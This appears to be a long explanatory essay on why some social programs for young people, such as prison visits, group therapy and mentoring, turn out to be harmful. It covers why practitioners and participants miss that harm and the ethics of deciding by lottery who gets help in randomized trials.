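If the danger comes from putting troubled teenagers together, adding well-behaved ones should reduce it. A trial in St. Louis, published in 1983, randomly assigned boys with conduct problems either to activity groups made up entirely of such boys or to groups where each was the only one. Those in the mixed groups behaved better during sessions and reported that their behaviour elsewhere had improved, while those in the unmixed groups reported that theirs had got worse. Boys in the unmixed groups did worst when their leaders were inexperienced. But this evidence comes only from the boys' own reports and from people who watched the groups. The mixed groups also had 8 to 14 well-behaved boys for every troubled one, which few services could arrange.

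Mager and colleagues expected similar results in Kentucky but found the opposite. They randomly assigned 65 pupils with behaviour problems either to unmixed groups, made up only of such pupils, or to mixed groups, in which two thirds of the members were well behaved. By the end, parents and teachers rated the pupils in the unmixed groups as better behaved. Those in the mixed groups had received more encouragement for misbehaving, which seemed to account for their worse scores. The trial therefore supports the idea that peers' reactions matter, but not that well-behaved peers react better. There were only four unmixed groups, and the difference had disappeared six months later.

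A Dutch trial in 64 classrooms got better results by having teachers seat disruptive children next to well-liked, well-behaved classmates and away from each other. UCLA's *About Peer Contagion Effects* reports that the disruptive children's behaviour improved, according to their teachers, and that their new neighbours did not become more aggressive. The neighbours did become slightly less popular, a small harm to children who had not needed help.

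*Substance Use Outcomes from Two Formats of a Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention* describes a trial that tested more directly whether groups are the problem, by comparing group and individual versions of Coping Power, a course for aggressive children. *Disruptive Behavior Disorders* reports that in a six-year follow-up of 360 children, those with poor self-control had a smaller rise in substance use risk after individual help, while those with better self-control did better in groups. If this subgroup finding holds up, a general ban on groups would be bad for some of the children it was meant to protect.

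### Labelling

A program can also do harm by labeling the people it is meant to help. Once a court or school has identified a boy as a delinquent, adults may watch him more closely and expect less of him, and he may start to see himself as a delinquent too.

The most relevant trials compare sending young offenders through the juvenile court with diverting them, which means dropping the case or referring them to a service. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles*, a 2010 review by Anthony Petrosino and two colleagues, covered 29 randomized trials with 7,304 young people. On average, those who went through the court seemed to offend more than those who did not. This held for how many reoffended, how often and how seriously, and for the offending they reported themselves. Their own reports matter because closer police attention could raise the official figures without any change in behaviour.

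These trials are a good reason not to prosecute every minor offence, but they don't isolate the effect of the label. A court case can also bring supervision and missed school, and some of the diverted offenders got services that may have helped them.

Labelling is also a poor explanation for many of these harms. Mindfulness and drug education lessons go to whole classes, so they single nobody out. Cabot included "average" boys in his study to avoid a stigma. Labelling is more plausible in Charleston, where classmates could see who left the room for help, but its effects there would be hard to distinguish from those of contagion.

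### Raised hopes, dependence and displaced help

McCord's favourite explanation for the Cambridge-Somerville results was that the boys had absorbed hopes and values from fairly privileged counsellors whose opportunities they didn't share. Her son told Freakonomics Radio that she died before she could test it, so the answers to her 1970s questionnaires remain the main evidence. In a new trial, researchers could randomly assign some boys mentors from backgrounds like their own and see whether those boys did better.

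People may come to depend on help and suffer when it stops, but this can explain harm only from programs that last long enough for people to miss them, not from an afternoon in a prison or an hour of debriefing. When Sayre-McCord learned of his mother's results, he was himself mentoring a boy of about 10 or 12. He stopped, and told the boy that he had too much work. But if losing a mentor was what had hurt the Cambridge-Somerville boys, stopping may have been the worse choice. To test whether the ending causes harm, researchers would have to randomly vary how the program ends, for example by phasing out visits gradually for half of the participants.

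Help can also displace other help. Parents may leave a problem to the counsellor, or a teenager may confide in a professional instead of a friend. The planners of the Cambridge-Somerville study seem to have foreseen this, since Welsh and colleagues quote one of them as saying that counsellors should "supplement but not replace" a satisfactory relationship with parents. Displacement harms people only if the help they lose is worth more to them than the help they gain.

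Gottfredson's after-school trial provides some evidence of displacement. The pupils already had many other activities, and the program hardly changed how often they took part in organised ones. This could help explain why the program had no effect, but it does not show how a program could do harm. Displacement might have done harm in Tennessee, where many of the control children spent their days with a parent or relative. For that to explain the later test scores, though, care at home would have had to prepare children for school better than a year with a licensed teacher, and nobody measured what the children did at home.

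### Messages that backfire

Lessons meant to prevent a behaviour have to discuss it, and pupils may conclude that it is common or exciting. Gottfredson's after-school program included a drug and violence prevention course called All Stars. The leader who taught it most faithfully and got on best with the pupils also tended to laugh and smile at their stories about drugs. At that site, pupils in the program were more likely than the controls to think their peers did, and approved of, illegal and risky things (effect size 0.30). The two groups barely differed at the sites where leaders taught the course less well.

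An evaluation of another prevention course, Reconnecting Youth, found the same pattern. The teachers who followed the course most closely gave pupils the most encouragement for such talk, and their pupils had the worst results. In both cases better delivery went with worse results, the opposite of what we would expect if poor delivery were to blame, as supporters of disappointing programs often claim. Gottfredson admits that the result at her best site may have been due to chance or to something else about the leader.

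This explanation would also fit the University of Akron's drug course, after which more pupils drank and smoked. It would fit the baby simulators too, if girls did enjoy the attention they got with the doll. It is harder to apply to prison visits, where the prisoners tried hard to make crime look unattractive.

### Did anyone see the harm coming?

In most of these cases, researchers found the harm first and explained it afterwards. McCord offered four explanations along with her 1978 results, and the theory about summer camps came 21 years later. When several explanations fit one result equally well, their fit is weak evidence for any one of them.

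*London Education and Inclusion Project (LEIP)* shows how hard it can be to explain why a program had a bad result. The program, meant to prevent school exclusions, had null and negative results, so researchers compared pupils by how many sessions they had attended. Pupils who attended some sessions, but no more than three quarters, reported more exclusions than the controls, while those who attended none or nearly all did not. Partial help may be harmful, but pupils who are excluded from school also miss sessions, so the exclusions may have caused the partial attendance.

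Some people predicted harm, but they were not always right. By 1975, long before the Oregon results, researchers had raised concerns about grouping delinquents together. Some critics also expected boot camps to increase crime, but the average effect on reoffending was almost exactly zero. Mager and colleagues predicted that unmixed groups would do worse than mixed ones, but the unmixed groups did better.

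Plausible theories of benefit have done no better. The Oregon groups used methods with a good record elsewhere, and D.A.R.E. rested on a reasonable account of why children try drugs. Researchers can use a theory to decide which harms to measure, but they still have to test it. In 2010, Gottfredson wrote that all the evidence for contagion in programs was still correlational, and she proposed an experiment. Every pupil would get the same prevention course, but researchers would randomly assign whether the leader let pupils talk freely about drugs and crime or steered them away from those topics. They would then compare how the two groups behaved.

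## Why did practitioners and participants not notice?

Cabot's counsellors knew their boys far better than the researchers who later searched court records did. This didn't help them detect harm, because much of what people see while running a program looks the same whether the program is helping or hurting.

### Youths referred at their worst

Suppose a court sends 100 youths to a program after a bad six months, in which 60 of them committed an offence. Another 100 youths with the same record get no program.

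| | Offended in the six months before | Offended in the six months after |
|---|---|---|
| In the program (100) | 60 | 40 |
| Left alone (100) | 60 | 30 |

The staff see offending fall by a third and feel encouraged. But it falls by half among the untreated youths, so the program probably leads to ten more offenders than there would have been without it.

The improvement among the untreated youths is an example of regression to the mean. People selected at an extreme moment tend to be less extreme when next measured. In a simple example, 1,000 boys each have a 30 percent chance of offending in any six months, whatever they did in the previous six. A judge refers 100 of them, 60 because they have just offended and 40 who have not, for other reasons such as truancy. About 30 of the 100 will offend in the next six months, half as many as before, although no boy's chance of offending has changed.

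Real boys differ, and those who have just offended are more likely to offend again, so the fall is usually smaller. Its size depends on how well behaviour in one period predicts behaviour in the next. Suppose the boys in a district average two contacts with the police a year, the boys the court refers averaged eight in the past year, and the correlation between one year and the next is 0.4. If the spread is similar in both years, the referred boys should average about 2 + 0.4 × (8 − 2) = 4.4 contacts in the following year, a drop of 45 percent without any help.

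Professional evaluators have made the same mistake. In the 1970s, several studies of American programs for delinquents compared behaviour before and after and reported large successes, with delinquency falling by 60 to 70 percent whether the programs kept youths in institutions or in the community. *Artifact in Pretest-Posttest Designs* (Maltz, Gordon and colleagues, 1980) argues that much of this fall probably came from the way judges chose the youths. The similar results support this explanation, since it would be surprising if such different programs all worked equally well. Without control groups, nobody can say how much of the fall the programs caused.

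### Sixteen out of seventeen

The same reasoning applies to the 1979 film about the New Jersey prison visits, in which 16 of 17 teenagers stayed out of trouble for three months. In the first Michigan trial, 83 percent of the boys who did not visit a prison stayed out of juvenile court during the period measured. In the New Jersey trial, 89 percent of the controls committed no new offence in six months. At those rates, an average of 14 or 15 out of 17 teenagers would stay out of trouble without a visit. At least 16 would do so about 19 percent of the time at the lower rate and about 43 percent of the time at the higher one.

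The film also covered only three months, half as long as the New Jersey trial. If the controls in that trial offended at a steady pace, about 94 percent of them committed no offence in the first three months, the same rate as the film's 16 out of 17. The 1999 sequel's figure of 10 out of 12 is 83 percent, the same as for the Michigan boys who stayed away.

The film's figure of 16 out of 17 would be more impressive for a more delinquent group. Police arrested 67 percent of the California control group within a year. At a steady rate, about 13 of 17 such teenagers would have had no arrest after three months. So 16 out of 17 could be a success, a failure or neither, depending on how those teenagers would have behaved without the program.

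Other programs have advertised similar numbers. *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* mentions one called Wisetalk, which locked young people in a cell for over an hour with four or five parolees. Its organisers said that police had rearrested only 10 of 300 participants. That figure means little without a follow-up period and a comparison group. In the Kansas trial, both the teenagers who visited a prison and the controls improved, so anyone who watched only the visitors would have thought the program was working.

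### When to trust experience

Practitioners also rely on their experience, which in some jobs deserves a lot of trust. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expert judgement is real but develops only under certain conditions. Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the skill of people such as firefighters, tried to define those conditions in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009). They agreed that there must be reliable clues to what will happen, and that the person must have had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback.

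A nurse who senses that a baby has an infection can meet both conditions, because there are early signs and the nurse soon finds out whether the baby is ill. A counsellor meets them for only part of the job. Someone who tries to calm an angry boy can see within minutes whether it worked, and will probably get better at it over the years. But the counsellor gets almost no feedback on whether five years of visits make the boy less likely to go to prison. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise", and mention psychotherapists among the professionals at risk. Success with short-term tasks makes them confident, and they may feel just as confident about long-term judgements for which they have no such record, so their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

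People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell a story about an early twentieth-century New York physician who was known for recognising typhoid in its early stages. He felt patients' tongues before making his prediction and spread the disease with his hands, so his predictions always came true and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

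Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment "kind" when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" when it is missing or misleading. In a wicked environment, the cases people learn from differ systematically from the cases they want to judge. For example, a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. If the new hires also get excellent mentors, their success will make the test look better than it is.

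### The people who come back

Practitioners often learn from an unrepresentative set of cases. Suppose 20 of a counsellor's 40 former clients are doing well and 20 are not. If ten of those doing well come back to visit, but only two of the others do, the counsellor will see a success rate of 83 percent when the true rate is 50 percent. The error can also go the other way. A police officer who teaches a course, and later meets former pupils mainly when arresting them, may wrongly conclude that the course didn't help.

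When Freakonomics Radio asked Greg Boyle, the priest who founded Homeboy Industries, how he knew his large program for gang members in Los Angeles worked, he replied that no gang member would walk through the door if it didn't help. The program may well help, and attendance is good evidence that people want what it offers, which includes jobs and tattoo removal. But boys also went willingly to Cabot's summer camps. Attendance doesn't show how participants would have fared without the program, and it leaves out those who stopped coming.

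### Harm that is late or small

Some harms appear only after the practitioners have moved on. Cabot's counsellors would have had little reason to suspect harm until the 1970s, even if they had heard about the first two follow-ups. Tennessee's preschool teachers saw their pupils finish the year well ahead, but the children fell behind later, in other teachers' classrooms. In the English trial of mental health lessons, the rise in emotional difficulties appeared only at the later follow-up, months after the lessons ended.

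Harm can also be too small for one person to see. *Is Counselling Useful?* (Ring, 1995) gives some of McCord's counts for the Cambridge-Somerville men, who numbered 253 in each group. Forty-nine treated men and 42 controls had been involved in serious crime as adults, while 119 treated men and 126 controls had records for minor crimes. For a counsellor with 30 boys, the gap in serious crime is less than one extra offender.

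The gap in McCord's combined measure of bad outcomes was larger, at 42 percent of treated men against 32 percent of untreated men, but that is still only three more men in 30. If the program really caused harm of this size and every counsellor could have compared 30 treated boys with 30 untreated ones, about one counsellor in six would still have found the treated boys doing better by chance.

When a boy got worse, a counsellor would naturally have concluded that he needed more help. McCord's son told Freakonomics Radio that people who run social programs often accept that their help might not work, but spend little time considering that it might hurt someone.

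### What participants said

Participants often missed the harm too, even though they knew how their lives had gone after the program ended. According to Ring, about two thirds of the treated Cambridge-Somerville men, presumably of the 113 who returned McCord's questionnaire, thought that the program had helped them, and most had fond memories of their counsellors. McCord's son recalled men describing the mentoring as "one of the best things that happened in my life". Some told her research assistant that they would have gone to prison without it. *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (McCord, 1978) reported both these opinions and the comparison with the control group, which suggested that the program had done harm.

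The Illinois prison visits were even more popular. In interviews and postal surveys, the teenagers, their parents and their teachers unanimously supported the program, and the prisoners were also enthusiastic. The researchers still advised against continuing or expanding the tours, because they had found little sign of benefit and some hint of harm.

D.A.R.E. and debriefing were popular too. The 1994 report by Ringwalt and colleagues found strong satisfaction with D.A.R.E. in the school districts that used it, and people who have been debriefed commonly say it helped.

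### Why satisfaction ratings mislead

A man who says he would have gone to prison without his counsellor is guessing. He may be right, since a program that does harm on average can still help some people. But neither he nor his counsellor could see how his life would have gone without the program.

Participants can easily say whether they liked their counsellor, but it is very hard for them to tell whether the program changed how their lives turned out. Psychologists have found that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without realising it. A boy whose counsellor took him on trips and helped with his homework has good reason to be grateful, so it would be natural for him to speak well of the whole program.

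Participants also credit the help with a recovery that would have happened anyway, as staff do with youths referred at their worst. Someone who feels much better two months after a car crash may well attribute the improvement to the debriefing.

Everyone who answered the Illinois survey approved of the visits, including any teenagers who later got into trouble, so the ratings could not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. In California, the participants scored better than the controls on all eight measures of attitudes, yet police arrested more of the participants. Better attitudes are a more specific result than satisfaction, but they didn't predict the difference in arrests either.

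Even a strong link between satisfaction and good outcomes would not show that a program works. Suppose 60 of 100 boys like their counsellor. Of those 60, 12 offend, and of the other 40, 20 do. The offending rate is 20 percent among the satisfied boys and 50 percent among the rest, so satisfaction predicts success. But 32 of the 100 boys have offended, and if only 22 of 100 similar boys offend without a counsellor, the program has done harm. Easygoing boys may be more likely both to enjoy the visits and to stay out of trouble. Developers who train AI systems on users' approval face the same problem.

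### What ratings are good for

McCord had been wary of self-reports since graduate school, when she worked on a study that asked mothers how they treated their children. She disliked relying on their answers because she thought people can't be objective about their own behaviour. The Cambridge-Somerville study appealed to her partly because she could check official records instead. Ring goes further and calls testimonials for any treatment "completely worthless".

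Participants are still the best source on whether staff treated them with respect, whether they understood the lessons and whether they would come back. A program that does badly on these points will lose people, however effective it might otherwise be. Complaints can also reveal mistreatment that does not show up in reoffending rates, such as the strip searches of schoolchildren at the jail in Washington, DC.

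For some outcomes, such as pain or loneliness, no source is better than the participants themselves. Still, they can't report how lonely they would have been without the program. Researchers can get around this by asking a control group how lonely they are, but they can't ask a control group whether the program helped. The men's fond memories also have some value in themselves. The visits were probably a happy part of many boys' childhoods, even if they did nothing for their later lives.

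### How people received the results

According to Welsh, many people who ran social programs saw McCord's findings as an affront and feared that they would lose funding. Northeastern University's *This researcher faced pushback* describes a study of McCord's papers by Welsh and Heather Paterson, who found that she received hostile phone calls and that people yelled at her in public. They could not establish how much of this hostility was because she was a woman. McCord had also asked her team to call her "Dr. McCord" in letters because she worried that the male participants might drop out if they learned she was a woman.

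The press simplified the findings. The headline of Science News' *Thirty-Year Follow up* (1977) ended with "Counseling Fails", although the study had tested only one program. Some people concluded that social programs can't change anyone. McCord thought the harm she found showed the opposite, that programs could affect people's lives, and that researchers did not yet know how to make those effects good. Her son compares the study to the discovery that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused birth defects, which led nobody to conclude that doctors should stop prescribing drugs.

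But the fears about funding had some basis. In 2007, David Muhlhausen of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cited the study when he testified to Congress against a bill to expand federal work on preventing delinquency and gangs. The bill never passed, though there is no evidence that his testimony was the reason. Practitioners who expect opponents to use any bad result against the whole field have a reason to resist evaluation, even if they care a great deal about the people they help.

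Prisons found other reasons to discount the evidence. California's program continued after its evaluation ended, relying on testimonials from prisoners and participants. Some prisons wrote to Petrosino and colleagues that the research did not apply to their own visits. This may sometimes be true, because programs differ, but a prison can't know that its version is safe without testing it. Petrosino and colleagues suggest that such prisons run a rigorous evaluation with a local university. Others defended the visits as good for the prisoners who took part. Even if the visits do help prisoners, that would not justify putting teenagers at risk when prisoners could do other useful work, such as teaching one another to read.

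Finckenauer, who ran the New Jersey trial, called the wider pattern the "panacea phenomenon", in which officials, practitioners and journalists seize on quick, cheap cures for difficult problems. Television gave some sheriffs further reasons to take part. JJIE's *At 'Wit's End'*, a collection of reports from a juvenile justice news site, describes an episode of *Beyond Scared Straight* filmed at a county jail in North Carolina. According to the sheriff's website, the program stressed "education, not intimidation", but in the episode deputies and prisoners yelled at teenagers and humiliated them. The producers later gave the sheriff's office $10,000, which the sheriff said would pay for food and trips in the program's aftercare.

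Parents also kept looking for such programs. After versions of the review appeared online, Petrosino began to hear from people who asked how to get a teenager into one and had evidently not read the findings. He and his colleagues referred them to youth services instead.

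## Is it ethical to decide by lottery who gets help?

New York City's Homebase program offered families in danger of eviction advice, job training and emergency money to keep them in their homes. In the summer of 2010, 415 households enrolled in a trial of the program, and the city used a lottery to deny 207 of them its help for two years, though staff gave them the names of other agencies. The Manhattan borough president said the city "shouldn't be making guinea pigs out of its most vulnerable", according to The Tech's *‘Control group’ in NYC homeless study denied aid* (2010), and a councilwoman compared the families to lab rats.

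There is a serious objection to deciding by lottery. A family about to lose its home asks for help, and staff who have help to give and believe in it turn the family away so that researchers can learn something. The family bears the harm, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. In many trials the people who go without are children, who have no say. A doctor who withheld a drug she believed in to see how her patient fared without it would betray that patient, and it is hard to see why a caseworker should have more freedom.

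The city had advertised that more than 90 percent of Homebase families stayed out of shelters. Seth Diamond, its homelessness commissioner, replied to the critics that this figure didn't show the program had kept them out, since people who knew to look for Homebase might have been resourceful anyway. *Evaluation of the Homebase Community Prevention Program* (Rolston, Geyer and Locke, 2013), as reported by NLIHC, an American housing coalition, found that 92 percent of families in the program never spent a night in a shelter over two years, compared with 85.5 percent of control families. Diamond was right that the advertised figure didn't show the program's effect, but the critics were right that the program helped. The gap means that about 13 control families went into a shelter because they missed the program, with an interval from roughly 1 to 26.

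In other trials, such as the first Michigan trial of prison visits and the Perth trial of baby simulators, the control group did better. People who object to withholding a program usually assume that it works, which is what the trial is meant to find out. But a few harmful programs don't show that every program is as likely to harm as to help. Refusing a program to anyone becomes harder to justify as the evidence that it helps gets stronger.

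### How much doubt is enough?

Medical ethicists call the required state of doubt equipoise. The legal scholar Charles Fried held that a doctor could offer a patient a place in a trial only when unsure which treatment was better, as Miller and Weijer (2003) explain in *Rehabilitating equipoise*. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that this kind of equipoise is too fragile to be useful. A hunch can upset it, and so can the results from the first pair of patients, which count for as much as the last pair's. Under this standard, hardly any trial could properly begin, let alone finish.

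Freedman instead proposed "clinical equipoise", which exists when competent experts disagree about which treatment is better. The trial must also be able to settle the disagreement. A researcher may favour one treatment as long as she accepts that responsible colleagues favour the other, and she should tell participants if her preference is strong. Freedman reasoned that good medicine rests on evidence that convinces the profession, and that a patient whose doctor happens to have a hunch has no special claim to be treated according to it.

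Freedman's rule suits social programs, because the people who deliver them are usually convinced that they work. A counsellor who is sure that counselling helps can take part in a trial with a clear conscience if other informed people doubt it. A program that nobody doubts is harder, because the rule, taken literally, would forbid a trial of it even if everyone's confidence came from satisfied participants and before-and-after figures. It seems better to ask what the agreement is based on, and Freedman gives no weight to a preference that isn't based on public evidence.

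An earlier success can also make a trial look unnecessary. 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programs, notes that researchers may struggle to decide whether equipoise (real uncertainty about whether a program helps) remains after a successful pilot. The English trial of mental health lessons suggests that it often does, because both programs it tested had done well abroad before they failed in England.

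### When there isn't enough help for everyone

Social scientists are not their participants' doctors, so it is less obvious why they would owe participants the best available help. MacKay (2018), in *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs*, argues that the duty belongs to governments, which owe their residents things like housing and schooling. On this view, a government may run a trial only if experts know that each group's treatment is better than the best proven policy the government could justly afford, or reasonably disagree about whether it is.

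Homebase served about 5,500 households a year and turned away about 1,500 for lack of money. The trial did not reduce the number of families who got help, so the lottery only changed which families went without. MacKay doesn't think this is enough to justify the trial, because the shortage itself might be unjust. If the city ought to have paid for everyone, and no expert could reasonably have doubted that Homebase was better than nothing, then the trial wronged the control families. Before the trial, the main evidence for Homebase was that shelter entries had risen more slowly in six districts with the program than in six similar districts without it. A reasonable expert could still have doubted that the program helped, so the trial was probably defensible, even though the control families were worse off because of it.

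In *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization*, MacKay (2020) no longer treats equipoise as strictly necessary and points out that a lottery also distributes benefits. Drawing lots is fair when people have equal claims to too few places, but less fair when a caseworker can see that one family will be on the street next week and another could manage for months. Researchers can give the most desperate families a place and hold the lottery among the rest, but then they learn nothing about the people they most want to help. In the Oxford trial of debriefing, the people most in need of help seemed to do worst.

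### Do people dislike experiments as such?

Some of the hostility to trials may have little to do with withholding help. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to prevent deadly infections by giving doctors a list of standard precautions as a reminder. Some participants read that the director had the list printed on every doctor's badge, others that he had it put on a poster in every room, and others that he randomly assigned patients to one method or the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the appropriateness of the badge 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. Health workers reacted similarly.

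Meyer and colleagues analysed written comments from four studies. Among participants who read about an experiment, 18 percent complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a policy imposed on everyone made this complaint, although nobody had asked the people it affected either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose 30 percent of guests can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts. A dessert with either ingredient is unacceptable to 30 percent of guests, but a lottery between the two desserts is unacceptable to 60 percent, even if none of them objects to lotteries. The right comparison is therefore between the experiment and whichever policy each person likes less. Participants had rated only one policy each, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated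 the rating of the less-liked policy by pairing ratings from different people. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the experiment averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policy 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They also thought the hospital scenario was unfair, because only the people who read about the experiment learned that the director was leaving out a reminder that might save lives.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then had 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. About a quarter objected to the experiment but to neither policy. This is good evidence that some people dislike experiments as such, but across the scenarios 37 percent ranked the experiment best, compared with 44 percent who ranked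 it worst.

Researchers still dispute how far this aversion extends beyond the scenarios. A 2023 replication by Nina Mazar and colleagues concluded that it was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that the replication's null findings showed little because its procedure had been changed, perhaps enough to make participants stop paying attention. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, found aversion in 28 to 57 percent of people, depending on the scenario.

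Voters seem more accepting of experiments on real policies. Dur, Non and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, surveyed 2,114 people in the Netherlands and found majority support for experiments on five of six proposed policies. Unequal treatment and lack of consent each concerned only about a third of respondents. Officials may be the greater obstacle to experiments. According to *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, policymakers wanted fewer experiments after one showed that a widely used program didn't work, while public support stayed high.

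These surveys can't show whether a trial is right, but they do reveal an odd double standard. If it is wrong to give untested lessons to half the schools in a district without asking, giving them to all the schools without asking is hardly better.

### Consent when a whole school takes part

The trials of mindfulness lessons and baby simulators assigned whole schools rather than individual pupils. A pupil can refuse to fill in a questionnaire, but she can't easily avoid what her class is taught. Similarly, a resident who objects to a new policing scheme can't keep it out of the town. Telling people about a trial can also change how they behave. Some scholars accept trials without individual consent when the risk is low, or when the institution could have changed its policy without asking anyone. Vogt and colleagues report that ethics boards usually waive consent for low-risk trials that would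 be impractical if it were required.

The weak point is the judgement that the risk is low. Most people would have judged a weekend with a doll or ten lessons on mindfulness to be low-risk. A school can at least tell parents about the trial and let them withdraw their children from both the lessons and the data collection.

American federal rules on research normally require ethics review and consent, but they exempt tests of public service programs, according to *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs*, which cites the 2009 version. The exemption makes sense for a test of a new application form, but it is harder to defend when a program could harm children, because without outside review the agency that believes in the program may be the only one judging whether the trial is safe.

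Asking for consent can also give people little protection. Families who refused to join the Homebase trial could not get the program during the enrolment period, so a family facing eviction had little real choice. Being honest with people can also make them less willing to join. In a survey described in *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research*, patients were less willing to join a trial when told that experts were uncertain, although that uncertainty is what makes the trial ethical.

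### When to stop, and whom to tell

Freedman would end a trial once its results are so strong that no open-minded expert who saw them would still prefer the losing treatment. In many medical trials, an independent committee watches the results for this purpose. It can't simply stop the trial at the first significant difference, because every extra look is another chance of a false alarm. Testing at the 5% level on five evenly spaced looks raises the overall chance of a false alarm to about 14%. Committees therefore usually require much stronger evidence to stop a trial early on, and they may reasonably accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

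Stopping rules would have protected few of the people in this history, because the harm mostly appeared after the program had ended. In Tennessee, a rule might have backfired, because a committee that reviewed the results at the end of the preschool year would have seen a clear benefit and might have offered every child on the waiting list a place.

It is not obvious that researchers who find harm decades later should tell every participant. The Cambridge-Somerville men had a right to know what a study of their own lives had found. But even if counselling caused the whole ten-point gap in bad outcomes and helped nobody, about three in four of the treated men's bad outcomes would have happened anyway, so no one could tell a particular man that his counsellor had harmed him. The news might also spoil a fond memory, and the finding could later weaken. The case for telling people is much stronger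 when they can act on the news. Parents in Tennessee who heard about the third-grade results could still have arranged extra help with maths. Researchers could ask people when they join a study whether they would want to hear such news.

### Ways to avoid refusing anyone

The most common compromise is a waiting list, where half the applicants get the program now and the other half get it in a year. This works for effects that appear within the year, but after that there is no control group. McCord could not have made her thirty-year comparison if the control boys had got counsellors in 1946. If the program is harmful, the second half of the applicants are eventually harmed too. People on a waiting list may also put off looking for other help, which makes the program look better than it is.

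A staggered rollout does the same with places, using a lottery to decide which schools or towns start this year, next year or the year after. It suits a government that can't start everywhere at once, but it too can miss harm that appears late. It also relies on comparisons between different years, so an unrelated change, such as a new policing policy, can be mistaken for an effect of the program unless the analysis accounts for it.

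Officials who dislike lotteries can help everyone above a certain level of need, then compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike, and the help goes where the need is greatest. But this design typically requires nearly three times as many people as a lottery to reach the same precision, and it shows the effect only near the cut-off. Staff who want to help may also raise a family's score so that it qualifies. Most evaluations of state preschools use a similar cut-off, based on a child's birthday, and so could not have detected a later reversal like Tennessee's.

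Sometimes researchers can give everyone the basic help and hold a lottery for extra help. MacKay describes a trial in Seattle and the surrounding county that randomly chose which families with housing vouchers would also get short-term financial assistance and help finding a home. Of the families who got the extra help, 54 percent moved to an area with good prospects for children, compared with 14 percent of the others. Nobody lost a voucher, but because every family had one, the trial could not show whether vouchers themselves do harm.

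### May researchers test a harmful program again?

Freedman thought it unethical to test a treatment that has no support among experts, even if its supporters demand a trial. On that view, nobody should set up new prison visits meant to frighten teenagers just to see whether they still increase crime. Testing mainly educational visits could be ethical, because the old trials of such visits found no clear harm and experts could reasonably disagree about them.

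Many jails run the harsher visits anyway, and a lottery there would keep some teenagers out of a program that probably harms them. The trial would make no one in it worse off. MacKay allows some trials of inferior policies on roughly these grounds, if no other design would work, a better policy is unlikely to arrive soon, and officials are likely to act on the result. But an agency with the power and money to adopt the better policy should adopt it. A sheriff who can cancel the visits therefore doesn't need a trial, but outside researchers who can't may have a good reason to run one. They should first get the sheriff's written agreement to end the visits if the results are bad, because bad results did not end California's program.

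## How often is harm found, and who keeps a record of it?

Researchers have found significant harm in only a small minority of the programs they have tested. *When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) examined 15 systematic reviews of crime prevention, which covered 574 controlled evaluations of programs for offenders, families and children. In 22 of the evaluations, or about one in 26, people in the program offended significantly more than the comparison group. The evaluations produced 645 results, of which 61 percent were null and 36 percent showed a significant benefit.

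Chance alone would produce some of the 22. If all 413 results without a significant benefit came from programs that did nothing, about ten would still look significantly harmful. Drug courts, which supervise offenders through treatment, account for five of the 22. The review of drug courts covered 154 studies and found that the courts reduced reoffending on average. Even if they had no effect, about four of the 154 studies should show significant harm by chance. Welsh and Rocque think poor delivery very likely explains the five harmful results, but the original studies recorded little about delivery, and chance seems at least as good an explanation.

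Counting significant results also misses some harm. Five of the seven prison-visit trials count as null here, although the pooled result points to harm. The Cambridge-Somerville study and the Oregon groups for high-risk teenagers are missing from the count because none of the 15 reviews included them. 3ie's map of evidence on the rule of law rates confidence in Welsh and Rocque's review as "low". One in 26 is a rough estimate of how often evaluations report significant harm, and the share of programs that do harm may be quite different.

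### Little or no benefit

Rigorous trials find little or no benefit much more often than they find harm. In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, an American nonprofit, reviewed 90 educational programs and methods that the federal government had tested in randomized trials since 2002, and found that about 90 percent had weak or no positive effects. *The most important lesson from 20 years of federally funded educational RCTs* (Tyler and Drew, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 141 large trials in education. The average effect size was 0.06, which would move a child from the middle of the class to about the 52nd percentile. Most of the trials were too imprecise to distinguish an effect of that size from none.

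With an average this close to zero, many programs could be slightly harmful. If the true effects of school programs followed a bell curve around 0.06, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.1, about 27 percent of programs would do some harm and about 14 percent would set pupils back by more than 0.05. With half that standard deviation, the figures would be about 12 and 1 percent. To detect a setback of 0.05 with 80 percent power, a trial would need about 6,300 pupils in each group, and more if it assigned whole schools. The rate of harm therefore depends heavily on how small a setback is counted as harm, and few trials can detect small setbacks.

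### Why the true rate is unknown

Most programs never go through a controlled evaluation, and those that do aren't a random sample. Agencies that welcome evaluators may run better programs than agencies that refuse them, so the measured rate of harm could be too low. It could also be too high if researchers seek out programs they already doubt.

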